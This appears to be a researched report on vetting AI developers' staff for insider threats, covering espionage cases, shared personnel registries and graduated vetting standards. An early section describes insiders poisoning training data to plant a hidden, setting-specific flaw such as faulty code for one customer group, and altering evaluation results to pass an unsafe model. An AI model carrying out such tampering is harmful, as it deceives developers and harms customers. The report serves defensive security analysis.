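# Vetting AI Developers' Staff for Insider Threats and Sharing Vetting Information Between Firms

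## What is insider risk at an AI developer?

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation will harm it through theft, sabotage, disclosure or carelessness. Every employer faces some insider risk. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, face more than most because their staff work every day with things that foreign intelligence services want. These companies also hire quickly, recruit from many countries and lose staff to one another. One defence is vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history and ties before giving them access, then deciding how to act on the results. A firm can vet alone or share what it learns about staff with other firms, as employers in some industries do. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that AI developers share this information.

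### What an insider could take or damage

A trained AI model is, in storage, a very large file of numbers called weights. Arriving at those numbers is slow and expensive, but anyone who copies the file and has suitable computers can run the model. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, reckon that weights now embody billions of dollars of research, and that one compromised insider could carry off years of work in minutes. (Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security, as they disclose, but this particular point hardly depends on them.)

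A model's weights lose value as newer models appear. The code, techniques and know-how used to train it may stay valuable for longer, because a rival can use them to build newer models. Employees also remember some of this knowledge, which makes it hard to distinguish theft from ordinary work experience.

Unreleased models are another target for theft. Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model publicly. Staff may also work with variants that lack the public product's safety filters, so a thief would not need to remove them.

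Insiders may also target the training data, the safeguards and the evaluation results. A model learns its behaviour from its training data, so an insider may have reason to tamper with the data as well as steal it. Safeguards are the filters and extra training that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and evaluations are the tests a developer runs to decide whether a model is safe to use or release. An insider who can read the evaluation results may learn where the safeguards fail, and one who can alter them might get an unsafe model approved.

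Theft and sabotage hurt a developer in different ways. If an engineer copies a model's weights and sells them to a foreign company, the developer still has a working model but has lost control of the copy. The buyer can run it, train away its safeguards and use it for their own research. Security specialists call this a loss of confidentiality.

Suppose instead that the engineer takes nothing but secretly adds altered examples to the training data, so that the finished model writes faulty code for one group of customers and sound code for everyone else. This is a loss of integrity, because the model the developer is selling differs from the one it thinks it built.

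Sabotage of this sort may stay hidden for a long time because models learn their behaviour from examples. A reviewer of ordinary software can in principle find the bad line of code, but a model has no such line to find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that routine performance tests reveal crude damage, which makes a model slower or less able, whereas a behaviour that appears only in a particular setting can go unnoticed during evaluation. (They call only the crude kind "sabotage" and the hidden kind "subversion"; in ordinary security usage both are sabotage.) Insiders also have an advantage over outsiders, who can seldom reach the data for the later stages of training because most of it is private. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers screen this data less strictly than text from the public web.

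Tampering with one model can also damage others, because models now help to produce training data and grade other models. Delaney and colleagues warn that the effects could compound over time. The likelihood of such attacks is a matter of judgement. Banerjee and Aarne rate an attack on a model's integrity by insiders as moderately likely and one by a foreign state as even more likely, though the two overlap when a state recruits an employee.

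### Who counts as an insider

Two quite different definitions of "insider" are in use. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider narrowly as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, so most employees are not insiders. Security agencies in at least three countries use a much broader definition. Since May 2023, NPSA, the British government's adviser on protective security, has defined an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's people, sites, systems or information. *Secure your team*, guidance from New Zealand's security intelligence service (NZSIS), uses the same wording. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, uses nearly the same wording, and its examples include vendors, custodians and repair staff.

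Either definition will do, according to CREST's *Ten top tips on insider risk*, a digest of Martin's textbook, provided people spell out which one they mean. The broad one suits the subject of vetting better, since a firm has to vet everybody with access and most of them will never do anything wrong. It also takes in former staff, who leave with whatever they remember. (Martin and Mercer, like the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also apply the language of insiders to AI systems, which is a separate problem from that of human staff.)

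Harmful insiders differ mainly in when they formed the intention to do harm and who, if anyone, is behind it. NZSIS places them on a spectrum of intent. At the far end are people it calls "seeded", who join in order to do harm, such as an agent whom a foreign state has steered into the job. Others join honestly and come under outside pressure later, when a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group pays them or threatens their family.

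Some insiders act without any outsider's involvement, out of grievance, conviction or greed. CISA describes employees who want to get even over a missed promotion or a dismissal, and others who take a firm's intellectual property in the false hope that it will advance their careers. Other insiders are careless and mean no harm, such as an employee who knowingly breaks a rule by emailing sensitive material to a personal account to finish work at home. NZSIS says that unintentional acts are more common than deliberate ones.

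State-linked risk, the risk that a person acts for a foreign state willingly, for pay or under pressure, can overlap with any of these kinds. It includes both the agent who arrives with instructions and the trusted colleague of five years who is approached at a conference. Martin and Mercer think that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power can do the most harm. They also report that most known insiders turned after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common.

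A trained agent with a state's help is the sort of insider a firm is least likely to catch, and CREST warns that the number of known cases in an organisation really measures its ability to detect them. We therefore cannot tell from known cases whether infiltration is rare or well hidden.

Somewhat more is known about how an honest recruit becomes a threat. NZSIS uses a model called the critical pathway, adapted from the researcher E. Shaw's work. It begins with predispositions the person brings to the job, such as a history of breaking rules or troubling contacts outside work. Stress follows, perhaps from debt or a quarrel with a manager. Colleagues may notice worrying behaviour, and the employer may make things worse by ignoring it or by reacting in a way that alienates the person further. Most people who enter this path never commit an insider act. Some recover with a little support, and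 others resign.

### Measures before trust, measures after trust, and foundations

Personnel security is the general name for what organisations do about insider risk. Martin and Mercer divide it into three categories. Pre-trust measures come before an organisation gives a person access, and in-trust measures come afterwards. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both.

Hiring checks are pre-trust measures. An employer normally confirms the applicant's identity from documents, looks for a criminal record, and verifies the stated education and work history. A more thorough employer may also look for serious financial problems, psychological vulnerabilities or known ties to hostile groups. Martin and Mercer use "vetting" for this stage alone, but others use it for all of personnel security.

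In-trust measures include confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, software that flags unusual behaviour on the network, and aftercare for people in trusted posts. They also include continuous vetting, which means repeated or automatic checks on people who already have access, because their circumstances can change. Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI developers renew their checks periodically, and whenever someone's access changes significantly, to catch new financial problems or odd patterns of foreign travel.

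When vetting turns something up at either stage, someone must decide whether it should bar the person from access or limit their access. This decision is called adjudication. The facts alone seldom settle it. A large debt, for example, may leave an applicant open to bribery, or it may just be a mortgage.

Hiring checks can only find what exists on the day they are done. A seeded insider already has something to hide, but a foreign intelligence service may be helping to hide it. Someone who turns three years later, after a divorce and an approach from a stranger, has nothing to hide when hired. Carelessness rarely shows up in official records. Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

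Martin and Mercer argue for personnel security, but they concede that many of its established practices rest on limited evidence. They also acknowledge that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of which staff will turn against their employer.

### What the next employer cannot see

Each employer sees only part of a person's career. Suppose an engineer at one AI developer starts opening files unrelated to their work. The security team asks about it and gets answers that are not quite satisfactory, but nobody can prove anything. Before the inquiry finishes, the engineer resigns and applies to a competitor.

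The competitor's checks find no criminal record, because the engineer was never prosecuted. The degree is real, and the first firm confirms the dates of employment. Standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and employment verification, according to Gekker and colleagues, so they would not reveal the episode. The first firm has little reason to volunteer it, because it has proved nothing, it may fear a lawsuit, and the company asking is a rival. The engineer therefore arrives with no adverse record, meaning no entry anywhere of something they did, or may have done, that bears on trust.

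Continuous vetting does not close the gap, because it starts afresh with each employer and the old network logs stay with the old firm. The new employer therefore loses relevant history, such as earlier rule-breaking, which the critical pathway lists as a predisposition. A pattern can also go unnoticed, since three firms might each see one odd episode with an innocent explanation and not know about the other two.

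Gekker and colleagues describe a similar problem with security incidents: when one AI organisation discovers a failure or attack, the others often don't know about it until it happens again. The argument for sharing information about staff rests on what hiring checks leave out rather than on any count of suspects who have moved between AI developers. Security agencies already treat bad departures as a time of risk. When the American agency CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, it added guidance on "adverse employee separations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*.

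One possible remedy is a shared registry, a store of personnel records that several organisations contribute to and several may query. In the engineer's case, the first firm would be the contributor, which files a record, and the competitor would be the querying firm, which asks about a candidate. A third body would probably be the operator, which runs the system, and the engineer would be the subject of the record.

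The engineer may also be innocent. People open the wrong files out of curiosity or by mistake, and they resign during an inquiry because being under suspicion is miserable. A wrongly suspected employee can currently leave the suspicion behind by changing jobs, but a registry would prevent innocent and guilty people alike from doing so.

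## Would checks at hiring have stopped the known cases?

A shared registry could harm innocent people, which is easier to justify if the registry would have stopped people who got past ordinary hiring checks. Few public cases are available to test this. Prosecutors have charged engineers at Google and OpenAI, xAI has sued one of its former engineers, and North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies.

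For each case, we can ask what the employer could have known at hiring, who knew it, and whether a record shared between firms would have contained it. Only the North Koreans are known to have been deceiving their employer already when they started.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Nothing in the published accounts of those years would have worried a recruiter.

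Ding began taking files three years later. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He took know-how for building the machines that train models, rather than a finished model.

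Over the same period he was also pursuing work in China. In June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government scheme to attract skilled people to China. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company, and that an intern used his Google badge while he was away to make him appear to be in the office. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

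A hiring check in 2019 could not have found any of this, because none of it had happened yet. By 2023 plenty of people in China knew about it. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026), a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies counter economic espionage, stressed that Ding pitched the stolen designs openly to investors. A Google investigator who could read Chinese and was looking for employees with outside companies might have found Ding in 2023, which is an argument for continuous vetting. Foreign pay is harder to spot. Lyons points out that American law does not require foreign bodies to disclose who takes part in their talent programmes, so an employer cannot tell whether a new recruit is drawing a second salary from one.

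A shared registry would not have helped either. The published accounts mention no trouble at Ding's earlier employers, so Google would probably have found no adverse record when it hired him. Google could have filed a record after discovering the copying, but by then Ding meant to run his own company rather than join a competitor. After a grand jury indicted him in March 2024, anyone could find the charges without a registry.

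The court outcome affects what such a record should contain. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

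Federal investigators had search powers, years to work and an eleven-day trial, but could not prove Ding's link to the Chinese state. A company's security team will seldom be able to prove more. A company could accurately record that Ding copied files and hid outside jobs, but not that he spied for China.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet decided the case.

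Prosecutors say that on 30 September OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could book. Staff then installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October, according to La Nación's *Surgen más datos sobre el empleado de OpenAI que puso el micrófono*. Prosecutors also say that he asked an AI tool to list OpenAI's meeting rooms, and that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder. The couple and another relative allegedly had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

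In a later filing, prosecutors said his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They also alleged he had searched for internal details of OpenAI's dealings with Saudi officials. His lawyers replied that he was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which retells a Financial Times report.

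Prosecutors have not accused him of spying. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported that in November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. But at a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

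Alfozan's CV would have reassured most recruiters. He had a degree from MIT, about five years at Meta and permanent residence in the United States. His links to Saudi Arabia were also easy to find. NGMisr's *فريق من الكفاءات السعودية بوادي السيليكون ينشئ مركزاً عالميا لخدمة الاقتصاد المحلي*, an Arabic article from his time at Meta, describes how he started a group of Saudi engineers in Silicon Valley to advise companies and institutions in the kingdom. RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, made him a venture partner and gave a member of the royal family the same title. The Stanford Review's *Stanford’s Saudi Student Group Backed & Guided by OpenAI Spying Defendant* dates the appointment to early 2025, months before he joined OpenAI. (Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* puts it in 2023.)

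So a thorough check by someone who read Arabic would have found these ties. It is much less clear what OpenAI should have done about them. Engineers who emigrate often stay in touch with colleagues at home, and advising institutions there is neither secret nor suspicious. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026) reports that a member of OpenAI's national security team estimated that a significant number of the company's employees are not American citizens. A rule against ties like Alfozan's could therefore exclude many harmless people.

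The more troubling contacts were private. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family often messaged Alfozan on WhatsApp during 2025 and 2026, urging him to return to Riyadh and work on an AI project. He agreed that the kingdom needed him but said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock vested, according to Mint's *As AI race heats up, so does battle for talent* (2026). An ordinary hiring check would not have found these messages, and on their face they look like a job offer.

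A record from another firm would probably not have helped, because the published accounts describe no security incident at Meta or at Nash, the start-up where he worked next. OpenAI now has plenty to report about him, but newspapers around the world have already named him, so other employers could find out about him without a shared record.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleges that he copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly before resigning to take a job at OpenAI. A shared registry should be most useful for moves like this, between competing AI developers. But xAI's allegations, which are one side's claims in a civil suit, don't suggest that Li was already planning to take files when xAI hired him.

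Only xAI could have warned OpenAI, but by its own account it noticed the copying after Li had accepted OpenAI's offer and resigned. A registry entry might still have reached OpenAI before his first day. The lawsuit gave much the same warning within weeks, in public, where Li could answer it.

The case also suggests that firms, if they had a registry, might use it to report disputes over commercial secrets, which need not involve a foreign state. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint mentions xAI's suit alongside litigation between Apple and OpenAI over similar claims about poached employees. With such a registry, OpenAI would have to judge how far to trust an accusation from a rival that had just lost an engineer to it.

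### North Korean workers under stolen names

North Korean IT workers deceive employers from the start by applying for remote jobs under the names of real Americans. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to log in from there. The main aim is to earn wages for the North Korean government, although some workers have also stolen data and demanded money for it.

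Christina Chapman hosted such laptops at her home in Arizona. The Justice Department said her scheme used 68 stolen identities to place workers at 309 American businesses, including a Silicon Valley technology company and an aerospace manufacturer, and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Such an applicant may well pass a standard background check, because the name and clean record are genuine but belong to someone else. KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers after four video interviews and a background check. Its security staff noticed only when the new employee's laptop began to load malware. Meeting the applicant in person and carefully comparing their face with their documents would have had a good chance of preventing the hire.

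Sharing information between firms could also help, since the same worker may apply to several employers under different names. But an ordinary personnel record, filed under the name on the application, would blacklist the American whose identity the worker had stolen, while the worker moved on to another name. Firms would instead need to compare photographs, bank details and the addresses where they sent laptops.

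The table sets out the answers for all four cases.

| Case | What a hiring check could find | Who knew more | Would a shared record have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | An ordinary career | Partners and investors in China, from 2022 | No known earlier incident to record |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged; pleaded not guilty) | Public ties to Saudi Arabia | A member of the royal family, in private messages | No known earlier incident to record |
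| Li, xAI (allegations in a civil suit) | Nothing that is publicly known | xAI, after he resigned | Perhaps, but only after OpenAI's offer |
| North Korean workers | The false identity, with a careful check | Accomplices, and employers that had already caught them | Yes, if it held faces and addresses as well as names |

None of the four cases involves someone who secretly altered a model or its training data. They are therefore a poor guide to sabotage, which a developer might never notice.

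### When insiders turn

Four cases are too few to show when insiders usually become a threat, but two government research programmes have studied many more. CPNI, the British agency that became NPSA in 2023, gathered 120 cases from public and private organisations in Britain for its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). Only 6 per cent of the insiders had joined intending to abuse their access. Another 76 per cent acted on their own initiative after joining. In most of the remaining cases, an outsider recruited or exploited someone already in the job.

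If the figures are taken at face value, a perfect test for hostile intentions at hiring would have stopped about seven of the 120 cases. Hiring checks may also pick up a history of breaking rules or serious money trouble in someone who means no harm yet. CPNI listed poor pre-employment screening among the weaknesses it found at the employers concerned.

The 6 per cent figure also covers different kinds of insiders. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, which draws on the agency's collection of cases, sorts most computer misuse by insiders into five types: helping outsiders break into a network, taking sensitive information, looking up records illegally or corrupting a process, sabotage, and fraud. A clerk who commits fraud usually isn't working for a foreign government, so infiltrators could be much more common among state-linked insiders than among insiders in general.

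American research covers only spies. PERSEREC, the US defence department's personnel security research centre, has kept a database of espionage by American citizens since 1987, based largely on open sources. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) analyses the 173 people then in the database, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) extends the coverage to 2015.

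Most of these spies volunteered, usually by contacting a foreign government's representatives, according to the PERSEREC figures reprinted in *Espionage*, an American security guide. In one count of 140 people, 87 (62 per cent) volunteered, family or friends recruited 24, and foreign intelligence services recruited 29.

A volunteer in this sense is someone who offered to spy, not someone who took the job in order to spy. John Walker had served in the US Navy for more than a decade, and held a security clearance, when he approached the Soviet embassy in the late 1960s. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. Even perfect vetting when he enlisted could have found no spy, because he offered to spy only years later.

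Foreign governments can also buy help from people a company already employs. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he was paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for passing on private information about users linked to the kingdom's critics.

Both sets of figures fit Martin and Mercer's view that most known insiders become threats after joining. But both programmes counted only known cases, so they may have missed many infiltrators. If the pattern also holds for unknown insiders, AI developers should put more effort into watching for changes among existing staff than into deeper checks on applicants.

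If infiltrators are harder to catch than employees who turn against their employer after joining, the known cases will understate the infiltrators' share. In an invented example, 100 employees turn after joining and 20 others are infiltrators. Investigators catch 50 of those who turned but only two of the infiltrators. Infiltrators then make up about 4 per cent of the known cases but about 17 per cent of all insiders. Researchers cannot correct the published shares because nobody knows the true detection rates.

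PERSEREC's database covers only American citizens, so it cannot show whether foreign nationals are more or less likely to spy, and its typical case involves government secrets rather than a company's. Commercial theft is harder to count. Lyons told the Senate that companies do not report most economic espionage because they fear for their share price or their access to the Chinese market. He estimated thousands of incidents a year, compared with ten to twenty prosecutions, but did not explain how he reached that estimate.

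The most useful number for judging a registry would be the share of insiders who had already aroused suspicion at an earlier employer. The shares from CPNI and PERSEREC instead describe how people became insiders.

### Are spies already inside the labs?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, believes that Chinese spies have already infiltrated both companies. He told a podcast host he was "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The reported reasons are that the labs do little security vetting, have prioritised fast recruitment from around the world, and lack the hiring restrictions that defence contractors face. NDTV mentions no suspect or incident, and Coxon's estimate is an opinion about how easy infiltration would be.

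Coxon's opinion is not outlandish, since the labs have thousands of employees and secrets that several governments want, and Coxon would be right if each company had just one spy. A spy at OpenAI might also have had access to a lot of information. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain its model weights.

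Others have been just as confident on similar grounds. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal after Alfozan's arrest that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". An unnamed Middle East specialist told the Washington Post that the Saudi government was almost certainly involved in some way. By late November, prosecutors had hundreds of Alfozan's recordings but still knew of no evidence that he had acted for any foreign government.

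## How do AI developers vet staff now, and what does government add?

AI developers disclose little about how they vet staff, so most of the evidence comes from job advertisements, a stock-market filing and what employees have told reporters. The leading companies have become more worried about insiders since 2024. Much of their new effort goes into monitoring current employees, which makes sense if most insider threats develop after people are hired.

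### What developers do now

Gekker and colleagues noted that an ordinary commercial background check covers little beyond criminal records and past employment. Anthropic tells applicants in its privacy notice that it may collect further information for "pre-employment vetting" once it has decided to offer them a job. The same applies to consultants.

By June 2024 Google and OpenAI were vetting staff and recruits more closely for fear of Chinese espionage, according to Saxena's summary of a Financial Times report for the news site Asia Financial. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, was urging the companies it backs to do the same. Some employers buy such screening from specialists like Strider Technologies, which gathers data on how foreign agencies approach companies, including data on Chinese talent plans like the one Ding applied to. Its software flags people for a closer look.

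One security analyst told the newspaper that merely keeping ties to certain countries could leave a person open to exploitation, even if they wished the company no harm. That may be true, but a large part of the workforce at any leading AI developer has such ties, so having them can be a reason to start an inquiry but isn't enough to decide its outcome.

Since then the companies have recruited counter-intelligence staff. Anthropic hired 33 in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, according to Huxiu, a Chinese business site using data from Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring. These teams are growing fast but are small for companies with thousands of employees.

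The jobs have also become more senior. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's latest advertisement, for a senior investigator, asks for eight years' experience and a US government security clearance. Applicants must also know how to use software that detects sensitive data leaving the company or sudden changes in how someone uses the network.

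OpenAI trains staff to recognise when a spy may be approaching them. In one scenario, a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee and asks about their work. Trainers also tell staff not to wear the company logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. This training is meant for honest employees who would pass a hiring check but come under outside pressure.

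Some companies also restrict physical access. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces". In August 2026 it also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express).

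Senior executives may get the least scrutiny. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief of the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates that 90 per cent of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy ensnaring an executive. A recruiter of security staff described the difficulty in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, saying that security teams "don't have a veto."

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but did not explain what "strict" means. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, it warned investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and would probably keep trying. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays an accusation that Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment to strong insider-threat protection at ASL-3, one of the levels in its own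 safety policy. The accusation is about what Anthropic promised, and its actual vetting could be better or worse.

In April 2026, two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can reach the model weights, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and which jobs, if any, it bars them from. They requested answers by 26 May, but none of the nine companies appears to have published a reply.

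Banks has also worked on a clause in the annual defence bill that would make AI companies with government contracts report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Those reports would go to the government, so a rival company about to hire the suspect might not learn of them.

### Matching the checks to the access

A company cannot investigate every employee as thoroughly as those who guard the model weights, so graduated vetting concentrates on positions where an insider could do the most damage. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 legal analysis in Just Security that deals mainly with foreign staff, sets out three steps.

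Most staff need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists, such as sanctions lists. A designer or a payroll clerk, for example, would need no further vetting.

Staff would also go through a review of their "substantive contacts" abroad if they query unreleased models or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The term "substantive contacts" comes from American arms-export rules and covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties there, and other conduct that suggests a person might pass material on.

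The choice of countries matters a good deal. Such a review should find ties like Alfozan's post at a Riyadh investment firm. But the arms-export rules don't require a review for Saudi Arabia, so a developer that copied the government's list of countries would have missed that tie.

The third step is for the few people who could copy the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. They would need something close to a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, formal adjudication and continuous vetting.

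*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides staff more finely, into five sensitivity levels. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. A non-profit task force is drafting the standard so that developers can reach that level by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but not as representatives endorsing the result, and no developer has announced that it applies the five staff levels.

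| Sensitivity level | Checks | Duties the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also gives notice of travel; needs a second person's approval for critical operations |
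| 5 (custodians of model weights) | Interviews as at level 4; the most intensive monitoring | Also follows special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Even at level 1, the employee fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that applicants for US security clearances complete. The government's form is well over a hundred pages long and asks about past homes, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask much more of ordinary staff than Just Security does. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring finds something worrying.

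Ding copied Google's files over about eleven months, so even at level 5 he could have done it all between two screenings. The limits on second jobs look more useful. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out those convictions for lack of proof that he meant to help the Chinese government. A company can more easily prove that an employee failed to declare a job as chief technology officer elsewhere. A duty to declare such jobs gives the company a reason to act without proving espionage, though it still has to find out about the job.

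Graduated vetting also depends on keeping access narrow. If a company's code is as widely accessible as Reuters' sources said OpenAI's was, a large share of its engineers belong in the upper vetting levels. The company must either vet them all heavily or separate its projects first. OpenAI says it has separated much of its most sensitive work.

Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest that private companies can feasibly manage, but doubt it is enough against the governments they have in mind. A company can read public records, telephone referees and question the employee, but it cannot compel a bank or a foreign police force to answer. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists two further difficulties: how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring states such as California and Illinois will permit.

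### How American officials adjudicate

The US government has vetted people on a large scale for decades, and AI developers are borrowing from its methods. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes up to six steps. An agency makes a conditional job offer, and the applicant completes a questionnaire. Officials run quick database checks, and the agency may then grant temporary access. An investigator verifies the answers and may interview the applicant and others. A trained adjudicator then decides the case. Finally, the person enters continuous vetting.

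Adjudicators decide security clearances using a directive called SEAD-4, which contains thirteen guidelines. They include foreign influence, foreign preference, financial problems, criminal conduct, drug use, outside activities and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that may ease it.

If an engineer's parents live in a country that spies on the United States, the foreign influence guideline treats them as a concern because their government could threaten them. The adjudicator considers what the parents do, how close the family is, and whether the engineer's ties to America are strong enough to withstand such pressure. Where the parents live does not decide the case alone, because the adjudicator considers everything known about the engineer. The adjudicator resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security, which means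 against the applicant.

AI developers can easily copy the list of concerns, but the last rule, that every doubt is resolved against the applicant, causes more trouble. American clearances normally go only to citizens, whereas AI developers hire from all over the world. Doubts are hardest to clear up for someone who spent most of their life abroad, where a private investigator may find few records. A developer that followed the rule would reject many foreign researchers only because it knew little about them.

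### Nationality and export law

Export law gives American developers a separate reason to sort staff by nationality. If an engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats it as an export to that colleague's country, known as a deemed export. The company may need a licence even if the colleague is trustworthy.

The rule is a poor substitute for vetting. It exempts US permanent residents as well as citizens, so it would not have covered Alfozan. It also treats a newly arrived researcher with no suspicious ties the same as a compatriot who works for their country's intelligence service.

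Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have long managed deemed exports with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

AI developers would have to adapt the plans, because a model can produce controlled information on demand. An aircraft maker can log who opened which drawings, but an AI developer's file logs would miss a weapons-related answer that an unreleased model wrote for an employee. Just Security therefore recommends logging what staff ask the models and what the models reply.

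When a foreign employee needs controlled material, the company applies for a licence for that one person, includes their résumé, and must keep them away from the work until officials decide. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Arms-export rules are stricter, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects that developers may have to keep Chinese staff off some weapons-related evaluations, and argues that this is far better than barring them from advanced models altogether.

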